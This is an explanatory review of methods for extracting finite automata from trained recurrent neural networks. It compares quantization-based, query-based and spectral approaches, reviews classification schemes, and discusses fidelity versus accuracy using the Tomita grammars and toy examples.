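# Rule extraction from recurrent neural networks: the kinds of method and how they differ

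## Recurrent networks, finite automata and the basic extraction recipe

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a vector of real numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Rule extraction builds a symbolic model that behaves like a trained RNN. The model is usually a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and a fixed rule for moving between them. People want such models because they can read them, whereas what a network has learned is stored in weights that are hard to inspect. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) give credit scoring and medical diagnosis as examples of fields where someone may have to validate a model before using it.

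*Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Jacobsson, 2006), a doctoral thesis whose first part surveys the field, traces the link between neural networks and finite automata to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described finite automata built from idealized binary neurons. Algorithms that do the reverse, extracting an automaton from a trained network, date from about 1991.

### Two definitions with the same shape

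Jacobsson reduces a recurrent network to six parts: a set of input vectors, a set of output vectors, a set of state vectors, a start state and two functions. The transition function f gives the next state and the output function g gives the output, both from the previous state s and the current input x:

s(t) = f(s(t−1), x(t)), y(t) = g(s(t−1), x(t))

The functions f and g include the network's weights, biases and activation functions. An extraction method works on a trained network, so it matters little how f and g were obtained, and a method written for one architecture will often run on another.

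The role of f is easy to see in a second-order network, the type that Wang and colleagues study. Each input symbol has its own weight matrix. When a symbol arrives, the network multiplies the state vector by that symbol's matrix and applies a squashing function, which keeps every entry within fixed bounds. With only one hidden unit, each matrix is a single number.

For example, two toy networks of this sort read strings of a's and b's. Both start at h = 0.85 and accept a string if h is above 0 after the last symbol. In the steep network, reading b replaces h with tanh(3h), and reading a replaces it with −tanh(3h). The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1 with the same sign. The shallow network uses the same rules with 0.9 in place of 3.

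In both networks, reading b keeps the sign of h and reading a flips it, so h is positive exactly when the string has an even number of a's. The two networks therefore accept the same strings, whatever their length. They differ in the size of h, which depends only on how many symbols the network has read. In the steep network, the size goes from 0.85 to 0.988 and then settles near 0.995, so after a few symbols every state is close to 0.995 or −0.995. In the shallow network, it shrinks with every symbol, from 0.85 to 0.644, 0.522, 0.438, 0.375, 0.325 and so on, approaching 0 without reaching it.

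A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) also accepts or rejects strings. It consists of a finite alphabet, a finite set of states, a start state, a set of accepting states and a transition function that gives exactly one next state for every pair of state and symbol. For example, a DFA that accepts exactly the strings of a's and b's with an even number of a's needs only two states, Even and Odd. Reading an a switches the state, and reading a b leaves it unchanged. Even is both the start state and the only accepting state.

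Some tasks, such as predicting the next symbol, require an output at every step rather than only at the end. Moore machines and Mealy machines both produce such outputs. A Moore machine attaches an output to each state, and a DFA is a Moore machine with the two outputs "accept" and "reject". A Mealy machine attaches an output to each transition, so its output depends on both the state and the input symbol. The two kinds of machine have the same computational power. Jacobsson defines a network in the Mealy form because it includes the Moore form as the special case in which the output function ignores the input.

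| Part | Recurrent network | Mealy machine | Steep network | Automaton for an even number of a's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | vectors | finite alphabet | a, b (coded as vectors) | a, b |
| States | vectors, in general infinitely many | finite set | numbers between −1 and 1 | Even, Odd |
| Start | one vector | one state | 0.85 | Even |
| Transition | state and input give the next state | state and symbol give the next state | tanh(3h) or −tanh(3h) | a switches, b stays |
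| Output | from state and input | from state and symbol | accept if h > 0 | accept in Even |

The definitions of a recurrent network and a finite-state machine match row by row, except that the machine has finitely many states, inputs and outputs. When the network reads strings of symbols and outputs accept or reject, its inputs and outputs already come from finite sets, so extraction only has to reduce its states to a finite set.

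Some extracted machines are nondeterministic, meaning that a state may have several successors for the same symbol, or none. These machines recognize the same class of languages as deterministic ones but can be much smaller. Others are stochastic and attach a probability to each transition.

### Regular languages and minimization

A language is a set of strings, and a regular language is one that some DFA accepts exactly. The strings with an even number of a's form a regular language, but the strings that consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's do not, because a DFA would need a separate state for every count of a's and the counts have no upper limit. Every finite set of strings is regular, however, and a set of strings with a maximum length is finite. So some DFA agrees with any given network on all strings up to length 50, say, whatever the network does internally,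 though that DFA may be too large to be useful.

Many different DFAs accept the same regular language, since one can always split a state into two copies that behave alike. Minimization merges two states whenever every further input string leads either to acceptance from both or to rejection from both. The usual procedure starts with two groups, the accepting states and all the others. If some symbol sends members of one group to different groups, the procedure splits that group accordingly, and it repeats this step until no group can be split. Each remaining group becomes one state. The smallest DFA for a regular language is unique apart from the names of its states, so a researcher who knows the language that a network was trained on can minimize the extracted DFA and check whether it is the right one.

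### The Tomita grammars

That kind of check needs languages with known automata, and most of the field has used the same seven, from Tomita's *Dynamic Construction of Finite Automata from Examples Using Hill-Climbing* (1982). Tomita tried to learn automata from example strings without using neural networks. He made small changes to a candidate machine until it accepted every example in the language and rejected every example outside it. According to Watrous and Kuhn (1992), he searched among machines with up to eight states and found a recognizer for each of the seven languages.

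| Grammar | Strings it accepts | States in the minimal DFA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | only 1s (1\*) | 2 |
| 2 | repetitions of 10 ((10)\*) | 3 |
| 3 | an odd run of 1s is always followed by an even run of 0s | 5 |
| 4 | no 000 anywhere | 4 |
| 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 |
| 6 | the number of 0s minus the number of 1s is a multiple of 3 | 3 |
| 7 | a block of 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, any of them possibly empty (0\*1\*0\*1\*) | 5 |

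The wording follows Wang and colleagues, and the state counts come from *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network* (2024). For every grammar except 5 and 6, the count includes a rejecting state that the machine can't leave, which Wang and colleagues call a garbage state. In grammar 1, the machine stays in its one accepting state as long as it reads 1s and moves to the garbage state at the first 0.

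The languages are all simple, but they differ in how many strings they contain. Of the 1,024 binary strings of length ten, grammar 1 accepts one and grammar 5 accepts 512. On random strings, a model that rejected everything would have nearly perfect accuracy for grammar 1, but for grammar 5 it would be wrong on half the strings of even length.

*Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) writes the definitions over the letters a and b and warns that versions vary slightly from paper to paper. For grammar 3, Watrous and Kuhn forbid an odd run of 0s anywhere after an odd run of 1s, while the wording in the table restricts only the next run of 0s. The string 100110 is legal under the table's wording, because its single opening 1 is followed by two 0s, but illegal under Watrous and Kuhn's, because it ends with a lone 0. No shorter string separates the two versions. Both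 have minimal automata with five states, so two papers could report a correct five-state machine for "Tomita 3" and mean different languages.

### Clusters without transitions

The idea that a trained network might contain something like an automaton came from attempts to examine hidden states directly. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, introduced the simple recurrent network, which copies its hidden layer into a set of context units and feeds them back in at the next step. He trained one with 150 hidden units to predict the next word in a stream of short sentences made from 29 words. He then froze the weights, ran the text through once more and saved the hidden state at every word, which gave more than 27,000 vectors. He averaged the vectors for each word and applied hierarchical clustering, which builds a tree by joining the most similar items first. Verbs fell on one branch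 and nouns on another. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, and the animate ones into humans and animals. Averaging might have produced some of this order by itself, so he also clustered all the individual vectors, and no occurrence of a word landed on another word's branch.

Natural language has no agreed automaton to compare such a tree with. Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989), in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, therefore used strings from a small finite-state grammar that the psychologist Arthur Reber published in 1967. Each of the grammar's five letters occurs in two places, with different successors, so a network cannot predict well from the current letter alone. They trained a network with three hidden units on 60,000 strings. It then made no mistakes on 70,000 random strings, of which 0.3 per cent were grammatical, and none on 20,000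 grammatical ones. It also predicted the legal successors correctly throughout strings of more than 100 letters. When they clustered the hidden states, the groups matched the nodes of the grammar, whatever letter the network had just read.

Cleeremans and colleagues reported limits to this match. Within the cluster for one node, the states formed smaller groups according to the path by which the string had reached the node. A DFA's current state does not record that path. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, had likewise found that the hidden states encode information about the entire path. Clusters that matched the nodes appeared only when hidden units were scarce. With more units than the task needed, a network could pass the same acceptance tests without forming them.

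Small differences between hidden states can matter even when they look like leftover detail. Cleeremans and colleagues trained a network with 15 hidden units on strings of at most eight letters from the same grammar. After TSSXXV, the network correctly predicted two possible successors. After TSSSXXV, which is one letter longer, it predicted only one, because only one still allowed the string to end within the limit. The network was using these differences as a counter.

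A more basic shortcoming of a cluster tree, for extracting a machine, is that it groups the network's states but doesn't show the transitions between them. Elman noted that with clustering "the temporal relationship between states is lost". Cleeremans and his colleagues could work around this because they already knew the grammar and could label each cluster with one of its nodes. This isn't possible when the task has no known automaton. Jacobsson regards this as the problem that led to extraction proper. He also suspects that so much early work on data from finite-state machines predisposed researchers to look for such machines inside the networks.

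### The four steps

The remedy was to record, along with the groups, which group follows which on each symbol. Jacobsson finds the same four ingredients in most of the algorithms he surveys:

1. Quantize the hidden-state space, that is, divide it into finitely many regions.
2. Run the network on input strings and collect the states and outputs that occur.
3. Build the rules from the observed moves between regions.
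4. Minimize the resulting machine.

The order of the first two steps varies. A method can lay a fixed grid over the space before running the network, or it can run the network first and then cluster the resulting vectors, as Wang and colleagues do. Some methods leave out minimization, a standard routine, but it can remove many states because an extracted machine usually has more than it needs. In an experiment on the Tomita grammars, *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) obtained machines that were correct but not minimal. After minimization, they were identical to the known minimal machines for every grammar except the sixth.

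Most of the difficulty is in the first step, quantization. Jacobsson calls the regions macrostates and the single vectors inside them microstates. In the network, a symbol always takes a given microstate to the same successor. The extracted machine has only the macrostates, so if two microstates in one region move to different regions on the same symbol, the machine's next state appears random even though the network is deterministic. Quantization has discarded the information that determines which region comes next.

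The toy networks show how this happens. Dividing the line of possible h values at −0.5, 0 and 0.5 gives four macrostates, an outer and an inner one on each side of zero. The steep network never visits the inner ones, because the magnitude of its h is always at least 0.85. On b, each outer macrostate leads back to itself, and on a, each leads to the other. These transitions already form the two-state automaton, so no minimization is needed.

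In the shallow network, reading b moves h = 0.85 to 0.644, which is still in the positive outer region. But it moves h = 0.522, a value the network reaches after reading bb, to 0.438, which is in the inner one. The same macrostate so has two successors for the same symbol, and a method has to keep one of them or attach probabilities to both. Keeping either one gives the same result here. Both successors are accepting, and the symbol a leads from every accepting region to a rejecting one and from every rejecting region to an accepting one, so minimization merges the outer and inner regions into the same two-state machine as before.

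That result depends on placing the boundary at zero. For the steep network, any cut between −0.85 and 0.85 would give the right automaton, because no states lie in that gap. For the shallow network, only a cut at exactly zero works for strings of every length. With a cut at 0.1, the accepting states end up on the same side as the rejecting ones after enough symbols. Jacobsson lists, among the few assumptions that extraction methods make about the underlying network, that training will make its states cluster. Both networks compute the same language without error, but only the steep one forms clusters, so correct behaviour does not guarantee clustering.

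### What users want from the rules

How much this matters depends on why someone is extracting rules. Jacobsson distinguishes four aims, which can overlap. One is to learn a model of the domain, using the network only as a means of getting from data to rules. A user with this aim cares about accuracy, meaning how often the rules give the right answer for the task, and will be glad if the rules do better than the network. For this user the two toy networks are interchangeable, because the same two-state automaton describes the language of both.

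Another aim is to explain the network itself. For this purpose, fidelity, which is how often the rules give the same output as the network, matters more than accuracy. But even rules that always give the same output may leave out part of the explanation. The two-state automaton agrees with the shallow network on every string, yet it does not represent the steady shrinking of h, which in effect records how many symbols the network has read.

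A user may also want to verify that the network meets some requirement before using it where failure would be serious. An automaton makes this easier because it has finitely many states, and a search through them can settle many questions about all strings at once, such as whether the automaton ever accepts a string that contains a forbidden sequence. The answer applies to the network only to the extent that the automaton matches it.

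The last aim is to find the network's errors in order to improve it, which requires rules that reproduce those errors. Jacobsson compares a faulty network to a sick patient. Extracting rules for accuracy would be like using an instrument that describes the patient as he would be in good health, which doesn't help the doctor. He suggests marking the states of the extracted machine that are involved in errors and tracing each error back through the transitions to where it began. Training could then perhaps adjust the weights only in the situations that correspond to the marked states.

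## How extraction methods have been classified

Early work on rule extraction dealt mostly with feedforward networks, which pass an input through once and keep no state. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers on these networks and dates the first method to 1988. The best-known classification of these methods comes from *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) and is often called the ADT taxonomy, after its authors' initials. Most later schemes build on it or react to it.

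### The five dimensions of 1995

The scheme has five dimensions: expressive power, translucency, portability, quality and complexity.

Expressive power refers to the kind of rule a method produces. For a feedforward network, this is often a propositional rule, such as "if x1 and x5 are true and x2 is false, then class 1". Fuzzy rules use graded terms such as "high" and "low", and first-order rules contain variables and quantifiers. Finite-state machines are a fourth class in Jacobsson's account, which also draws on two later papers by the same group.

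Translucency is the degree to which a method looks inside the network. Suppose a network for loan applications has one hidden unit, which switches on when income is high and debt is low, and an output that approves the loan when the unit is on. A decompositional method finds one rule for the hidden unit and another for the output, then joins them into a rule from income and debt to approval. A pedagogical method treats the network as a black box. It tries combinations of income and debt, records the decisions and learns a rule from them. An eclectic method examines the units but states its rules directly between inputs and outputs. El Mekkaoui and colleagues point out that decompositional methods assume every unit's activation is effectively discrete after training, because otherwise "the unit is on" would not be a usable condition.

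Portability is the range of networks on which a method works. A method that needs a special architecture or training procedure is less portable than one that accepts any trained network. Quality covers the accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility of the rules.

Complexity is the time and memory that extraction takes. Jacobsson notes that authors seldom analyse it, although Golea showed in 1996 that rule extraction can be NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. For recurrent networks, the running time can depend on the number of hidden units and input symbols, how finely the method divides the state space, and the network's dynamics.

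El Mekkaoui and colleagues list seven surveys, including the one from 1995, and find that the later ones mainly sort methods by one dimension of the scheme, translucency. That dimension is among the least useful for recurrent networks.

### Why translucency separates so little

The value of a hidden unit in a feedforward network depends only on the current input, but in a recurrent network it also depends on the values of the hidden units at the previous step, usually including its own. A rule for a single recurrent unit would therefore refer to unit values one symbol earlier, which would need their own rules referring to values one symbol before that, and so on back to the start of the string. Quantization avoids this regress by treating the whole hidden state as one object.

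That approach fits neither the decompositional class, because it gives no rules for single units, nor the pedagogical class, because it reads the hidden state. In *Truth will come to light*, Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998) extended the 1995 taxonomy to more types of network, including recurrent ones. According to Jacobsson, they added an intermediate class, "compositional", for methods that analyse groups of neurons together.

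The new class included nearly all the methods for recurrent networks, so it did little to distinguish them. Jacobsson's 2005 survey summarizes the methods in ten tables, and only one describes a method that ignores the hidden state. In that method, Vahed and Omlin (1999) ran a network on every string up to a certain length, recorded its outputs and gave them to an algorithm for learning automata that Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin had published in 1973. Jacobsson knew of no other pedagogical method for recurrent networks.

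Most of the other dimensions also failed to separate the methods. Expressive power did not, because almost every method returned a finite-state machine. Automata were already known to be a special case. *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, an early survey by Baron, treats their extraction as a more restricted field next to the extraction of general rules. *Knowledge Extraction and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Schellhammer, Diederich and colleagues, 1998) remarks that propositional rules do not always suit what a network has learned, and gives the example of a network that has to induce a grammar. Jacobsson judged portability to be much the same for all the recurrent methods. Quality does vary, but it is a property of the rules extracted from a particular network, and the same method may do well on one network and badly on another.

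### Jacobsson's scheme

Jacobsson therefore sorted the methods mainly by three features of his own:

- Rule type: whether the machine is deterministic, nondeterministic or stochastic, whether it has the Mealy or the Moore form, and whether it gives one verdict per string or an output at every step.
- Quantization: which technique the method uses to form macrostates.
- State generation: how the method gets the network to visit states, either by searching, which means trying every symbol from every macrostate found so far, or by sampling, which means recording a run on given strings.

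He also recorded the type of network and the domain on which researchers had tried each method, though neither is a property of the method.

The study by Schellhammer and colleagues illustrates what Jacobsson's scheme adds. They took 106 sentences from a primary school reader, replaced each word with one of ten categories such as noun or verb, and trained a simple recurrent network to predict the next category. Under the 1995 and 1998 schemes, their method is compositional and produces a finite-state machine, like nearly every other method in the field. Jacobsson's scheme gives enough detail for another researcher to reconstruct much of the method: the machine is a deterministic Mealy machine, the quantization uses k-means clustering, and the states come from sampling the training text. K-means assigns each vector to the nearest of k cluster centres, where the user chooses k.

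The methods that Jacobsson describes differ most in quantization, with eight techniques by Jacobsson's count. Giles and colleagues (1991) divided the hidden-state space with an even grid and searched it. Zeng and colleagues (1993) also searched, but from the centres of k-means clusters. Watrous and Kuhn sampled, and they divided the range of each hidden unit into intervals that they could split or merge. Tiňo and Vojtek (1998) formed regions with a self-organizing map, a grid of reference vectors that adapts to the data, and turned the observed moves into a stochastic machine.

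A few methods fitted Jacobsson's criteria poorly even then. His entry under quantization for Vahed and Omlin's method is "N/A". Tiňo and colleagues (2004) built a "neural prediction machine" that clusters the hidden states and predicts the next symbol from the current cluster. It has no transitions of its own, because the original network keeps running and supplies each new state. Jacobsson's own algorithm, CrySSMEx, splits and merges regions while it refines a stochastic machine, instead of carrying out the usual extraction steps one after another. He counts this integration among its novelties, though his criteria still describe the parts of such a method.

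### Methods without a quantization step

Methods that did not fit the 2005 classification later became much more common. Many recent methods learn an automaton through queries, an approach that goes back to L\*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. A membership query tests whether the network accepts a particular string, and an equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton matches the network on all strings. The learner treats two strings as leading to the same state until it finds a continuation that makes the network accept one and reject the other. The automaton's states are therefore groups of strings, which the learner can form without seeing the network's hidden vectors.

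Some query methods also divide the hidden-state space. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) do so to check a proposed automaton against the network and to find strings on which the two disagree. Classifying their method as "quantization" would be correct, but it would wrongly suggest that the regions become the states of the final automaton.

Spectral methods are even further from Jacobsson's scheme. They produce a weighted finite automaton, which gives each string a number by multiplying one matrix per symbol. Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian (2018) extract such automata from a network's numerical outputs. They arrange these outputs in a table, with beginnings of strings as rows and endings as columns, and factorize the table into smaller matrices. The automaton has one state for each dimension that the factorization keeps. Each state is a coordinate, and a string usually has weight on several states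 at once.

State merging is harder to classify. The method in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) starts from a prefix tree, which has one node for every beginning of a string in a sample, and merges nodes whose hidden states are similar. This could be called clustering, and Jacobsson classifies a similar, older method by Alquézar and Sanfeliu (1994) as hierarchical clustering. That method builds a prefix tree from training strings and repeatedly merges the two closest states until a further merger would cause a contradiction. Jacobsson is less sure how to classify its state generation, and places the method among the search methods in one chapter and the sampling methods in the next. It is hard to place because the tree already contains the transitions, and every merger changes the states and transitions together.

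Bollig, Leucker and Neider (2022), in *A Survey of Model Learning Techniques for Recurrent Neural Networks*, organize the field around query learning instead. They separate methods that infer finite automata from methods that infer grammars, including context-free grammars, which can describe some languages that no finite automaton can. Most of the methods they cover use Angluin's approach and differ in how they check whether the learned model is equivalent to the network. They use L\* as their example, but note that it can be replaced by any other learning algorithm that uses the same two kinds of query. The part of the method that forms the states, which was central for Jacobsson, is therefore interchangeable here. The two surveys also have few methods in common, and the later one cites little of the 1990s quantization literature besides Omlin and Giles (1996).

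*Symbols and Neurons*, a broader and more recent review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, covers symbolic methods for explaining deep networks from January 2017 to June 2025. It divides them into three categories. Every method discussed so far would fall into the same category, symbolic knowledge extraction, so the taxonomy is too coarse to settle how to classify them.

### Thirteen methods side by side

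The table below sorts older and newer methods by what access they need to the network, how they form states, how they find transitions and what rule they return. In the table, "answers" means the network's outputs on chosen strings.

| Method | Access needed | How states form | How transitions are found | Rule returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giles and colleagues (1991) | hidden states, read and set | even grid | search over all symbols | DFA |
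| Watrous and Kuhn (1992) | hidden states, read | adjustable intervals for each unit | sampling | DFA |
| Zeng and colleagues (1993) | hidden states, read and set | k-means | search from cluster centres | DFA |
| Alquézar and Sanfeliu (1994) | hidden states, read | merging the closest states of a prefix tree | taken from the tree | DFA with a third verdict, "unknown" |
| Schellhammer and colleagues | hidden states, read | k-means | sampling, keeping the most frequent | deterministic Mealy machine |
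| Tiňo and Vojtek (1998) | hidden states, read | self-organizing map | sampling, with probabilities | stochastic machine |
| Vahed and Omlin (1999) | answers | automaton learner from 1973 | all strings up to a set length | DFA |
| Tiňo and colleagues (2004) | hidden states, read | k-means | none, the network keeps running | next-symbol predictor |
| CrySSMEx, Jacobsson | hidden states, read | regions split and merged during extraction | sampling, with probabilities | stochastic machine |
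| Weiss and colleagues (2018) | answers, plus hidden states for checking | strings with the same tested continuations | membership queries | DFA |
| Ayache and colleagues (2018) | numerical answers | factorizing a table of outputs | same factorization | weighted automaton |
| State merging (2022) | hidden states, read | merging similar nodes of a prefix tree | taken from the tree | finite automaton |
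| Muškardin (2024), in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning* | answers | strings with the same tested continuations | membership queries | finite-state machine |

The access column is close to the older dimension of translucency, which barely distinguished recurrent methods in 2005 but is informative again now that several methods use only the network's answers. The method of Weiss and colleagues would give the "eclectic" class a plausible recurrent member, since it examines the inside of the network but derives the states of the extracted automaton from the network's answers.

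The last column distinguishes the methods less clearly, because several quite different procedures end in a DFA. A reader who sees only the finished automaton can't tell whether its states began as regions of the hidden-state space or as groups of strings. This matters to a user who wants to explain the network, because each state from a quantization method corresponds, at least before minimization, to a region the user can inspect, whereas a black-box method provides no such link.

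### Portability beyond recurrent networks

The access a method needs also limits the networks it can work on. Jacobsson tried to list the requirements that extraction methods leave unstated. A suitable network should:

1. operate in discrete time;
2. have clearly defined inputs, states and outputs;
3. have a fully observable state;
4. let the user set the state, if the method searches;
5. be deterministic;
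6. stay fixed during extraction, with no further training;
7. preferably work on discrete data, because each transition of the machine has to carry a symbol.

He warned that such a list may be incomplete and that some requirements may be easy to relax. The last one, for example, can often be met by preparing the data. Researchers had already applied extraction to financial data after converting the values into symbols.

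Transformers and state-space models are two newer architectures for sequences, and they come out of this test quite differently. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It has no hidden state that it updates from step to step. To process a new token, it looks back at vectors it has stored for the earlier ones. A state-space model does carry a state forward. In its basic form, each layer computes

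h(t) = A h(t−1) + B x(t), y(t) = C h(t)

where x is the layer's input, h its state, y its output, and A, B and C are matrices. In some versions the matrices depend on the current input.

| Requirement | Transformer that generates text | State-space model |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete time | yes, token by token | yes, as run on a computer |
| Defined inputs, states and outputs | no state of fixed size | yes, taking all layers together |
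| Observable state | only the whole growing store of vectors | yes, with access to the internals |
| State can be set | only to a store from an actual text | yes |
| Deterministic | yes, up to the choice of the next token | yes, up to the choice of the next token |
| Fixed during extraction | yes | yes |
| Discrete data | tokens in, probabilities out | tokens in, probabilities out, for a language model |

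A transformer's store of vectors grows with every token, so neither a grid nor k-means can directly compare the store after five tokens with the store after six. A researcher could instead use the final layer's vector at the latest token, which always has the same length. But that vector and the next token do not together determine the next vector, because the transformer also uses what it stored about earlier tokens. Two texts could produce identical vectors at one step and different ones after the same next token, even if the regions were infinitely small. This can't happen in a recurrent network, because its hidden state and the next symbol determine the next hidden state.

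Sampling would still produce a machine from such vectors, though some of its apparent randomness would come from the missing part of the state. Searching is harder. A search can continue from a region by rerunning the text that first reached it, as a version of Giles and colleagues' method might do. But Zeng and colleagues' method continues from cluster centres, which have no stored vectors because each centre is an average that corresponds to no text.

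A state-space model can meet all seven requirements, because its layers together have the form that Jacobsson gives for a recurrent network, in which the next state depends on the previous state and the input. The state must include everything the model carries from one step to the next. Some designs combine the last few inputs before updating h, so the state includes those inputs as well as h. Extraction can still be impractical for a model that meets the requirements, because they don't limit its size, and a grid with only two intervals per dimension has more than a billion cells at 30 dimensions.

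Methods that use only a network's outputs don't need to observe or set its state, so in principle they apply to a transformer as readily as to a recurrent network. They still need a discrete result, such as accept or reject. For one group of methods, Bollig and colleagues assume that the network computes a score and accepts a string when the score reaches a threshold. A threshold would also work for the probability that a language model assigns to a text, although the extracted language would then depend on the threshold.

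The size of the alphabet is a greater obstacle. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion strings of length two, so trying all short strings, as Vahed and Omlin did, is infeasible. A learner that tests every symbol from every state would need 50,000 tests per state. Muškardin, who extracts models from recurrent networks trained on regular languages, considers what level of abstraction would let such techniques scale to natural language. Schellhammer and colleagues kept their alphabet small by training their network on word categories from the start. If a network is instead trained on actual words, which are grouped into categories afterwards, it may treat two nouns differently. The same input can then lead to different results at the level of categories, where the network is no longer deterministic.

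## Fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility

Extraction methods return an automaton whether or not it resembles the network, so users need ways to judge it. The 1995 taxonomy lists four criteria for quality: fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, called this the field's prevailing framework and gave the usual definitions.

Let X be a set of test strings. For each string x, write N(x) for the network's answer, R(x) for the answer of the extracted rules and h(x) for the correct answer. Then

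fidelity = share of the strings in X for which R(x) = N(x)

accuracy = share of the strings in X for which R(x) = h(x)

Zhou calls rules consistent if those extracted after different training sessions classify the test examples the same way. Comprehensibility is measured by the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. For an automaton, the nearest equivalents are the numbers of states and transitions.

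### Fidelity against accuracy

Suppose a network misclassifies 100 of 1,000 test strings, and an automaton extracted from it misclassifies 20. With two possible labels, they disagree on a string exactly when only one of them is wrong. They disagree on 80 strings if the network makes all 20 of the automaton's errors too, and on 120 if they have no errors in common. The fidelity is therefore between 88 and 92 per cent.

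| Automaton | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| repeats all 100 of the network's errors and makes no others | 90% | 100% |
| wrong on 20 strings, all of which the network also gets wrong | 98% | 92% |
| wrong on 20 strings, all of which the network gets right | 98% | 88% |
| always right | 100% | 90% |

The automaton with the lowest accuracy has the highest fidelity, a conflict that Zhou calls the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. Whenever the network misclassifies a string, the rules can repeat the error and lose accuracy, or correct it and lose fidelity. Zhou had encountered this with an algorithm that he and his colleagues published in 2003, which gave rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy in one configuration, and moderate fidelity and high accuracy in another. The four criteria gave no reason to prefer either configuration.

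Zhou recommends ignoring fidelity when the user wants an accurate, readable model to replace the network, and ignoring accuracy when the user wants to understand the network. In the second case, the user should even be suspicious of rules that are more accurate than the network, because they can't show how it works. Of Jacobsson's four aims, only learning a model of the domain calls for accuracy, and the other three call for fidelity.

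Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, agrees that there is no sensible halfway point between fidelity and accuracy. In earlier work, he and his colleagues had trained decision trees to imitate car-driving programs. The largest trees imitated the programs with over 99.9 per cent accuracy on unseen cases, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. Fidelity can still be a means to accuracy, because correct labels are often scarce, whereas a network can label as many strings as a researcher generates.

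Even high fidelity may not be enough for verification, because fidelity is an average. An automaton that matches the network on 99.9 per cent of strings could differ from it on the few that a safety requirement forbids.

Experiments on the Tomita grammars seldom separate fidelity from accuracy. If the network and the automaton are both right on every test string, fidelity is automatically 100 per cent. Jacobsson knew of no study up to 2006 that had tested the fidelity of automata from recurrent networks separately from their accuracy. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, did so by flipping the labels of two accepted and two rejected strings in the training data. They trained five types of network on grammars 3, 4 and 7, and extracted automata with k-means clustering at k = 20. All the networks were still at least 99 per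 cent accurate. Fidelity was between 0.89 and 1.00 for four of the types, but it was 0.98, 0.69 and 0.40 on the three grammars for the fifth, a network that multiplies the input and hidden-state terms together.

A fidelity of 0.40 is very poor for a task with two labels, because a single-state automaton that always gave the network's more frequent answer would match the network on at least half of the strings. Wang and colleagues attribute the result to this network's sensitivity to noise. But the network was 99 per cent accurate, and fidelity rose when they increased k, which suggests that the extraction caused the low fidelity. The figures come from a single trial.

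### The choice of test strings

Fidelity also depends on the strings in the test set. If a network has correctly learned Tomita's first grammar, which accepts only strings made up entirely of 1s, an automaton that rejects everything agrees with the network on 1,023 of the 1,024 binary strings of length 10. Its fidelity on those strings is 99.9 per cent, although it captures nothing of the grammar.

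One remedy is to test equal numbers of accepted and rejected strings, which reduces the figure to 50 per cent. Another is to report the two kinds of disagreement separately, as *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) does. There, a type I error is a string that the automaton accepts and the network rejects, and a type II error is the reverse. The automaton that rejects everything makes no type I errors but a type II error on every string the network accepts.

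Neither remedy detects every bad automaton. For example, one bad automaton accepts all strings with at most one 0. At length 10, it correctly accepts the one string that should be accepted and wrongly accepts only ten of the 1,023 that should be rejected.

| Test strings | Fidelity of "reject everything" | Fidelity of "accept at most one 0" |
|---|---|---|
| all strings of length 10 | 99.9% | 99.0% |
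| half accepted, half rejected, length 10 | 50% | 99.5% |
| half accepted, half rejected, length 20 | 50% | 99.999% |
| accepted strings only | 0% | 100% |
| rejected strings only, length 10 | 100% | 99.0% |
| ten 1s with any one symbol changed to 0 | 100% | 0% |

Only the last row reveals the second automaton's errors, because random rejected strings usually contain several 0s and so lie far from the boundary between the classes. Longer strings make this problem worse and also make balancing more necessary. Grammar 4, which forbids 000, accepts 504 of the 1,024 strings of length 10 but only about 6 in 100 million at length 200.

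Long strings are still worth testing, because networks usually train on short ones and may fail on longer ones. To test how robust networks are, Wang and colleagues drew 100 accepted and 100 rejected strings of length 200 in each of 30 trials, using only strings that the network classified correctly. For each string, they looked for a variant one edit away that the network misclassified, although the true automaton gave it the same label as the original. An Elman network (a simple recurrent network) withstood this test on only 4 per cent of the accepted strings of grammar 3. In the noise experiment, the automaton extracted from an Elman network on the same grammar had a fidelity of 1.00 on the ordinary test set. Wang and colleagues point out that the same procedure would test fidelity if the extracted automaton replaced the true one.

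No choice of test strings is right for every purpose. For programs that act in an environment, Bewley distinguishes the situations that the original program encounters, those that the extracted model would encounter if it were in control, and those that someone finds interesting, each of which gives a different fidelity. He therefore doubts a 2018 study by Bastani and colleagues, who fitted a decision tree to the situations that the tree itself would encounter and then analysed it to prove properties of the original program, which may encounter different situations.

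A reader also needs to know how a paper calculated its fidelity figure. The formula in the paper by Slimi and colleagues adds up disagreements, so a perfect match would score 0, but their tables show perfect matches as 100. For Tomita 6, they report a network with 99.89 per cent accuracy and a three-state automaton with 100 per cent fidelity. If both figures came from the same strings, the automaton must have reproduced the network's rare errors. That is unlikely for an automaton with no more states than the correct one, so the test sets probably differed.

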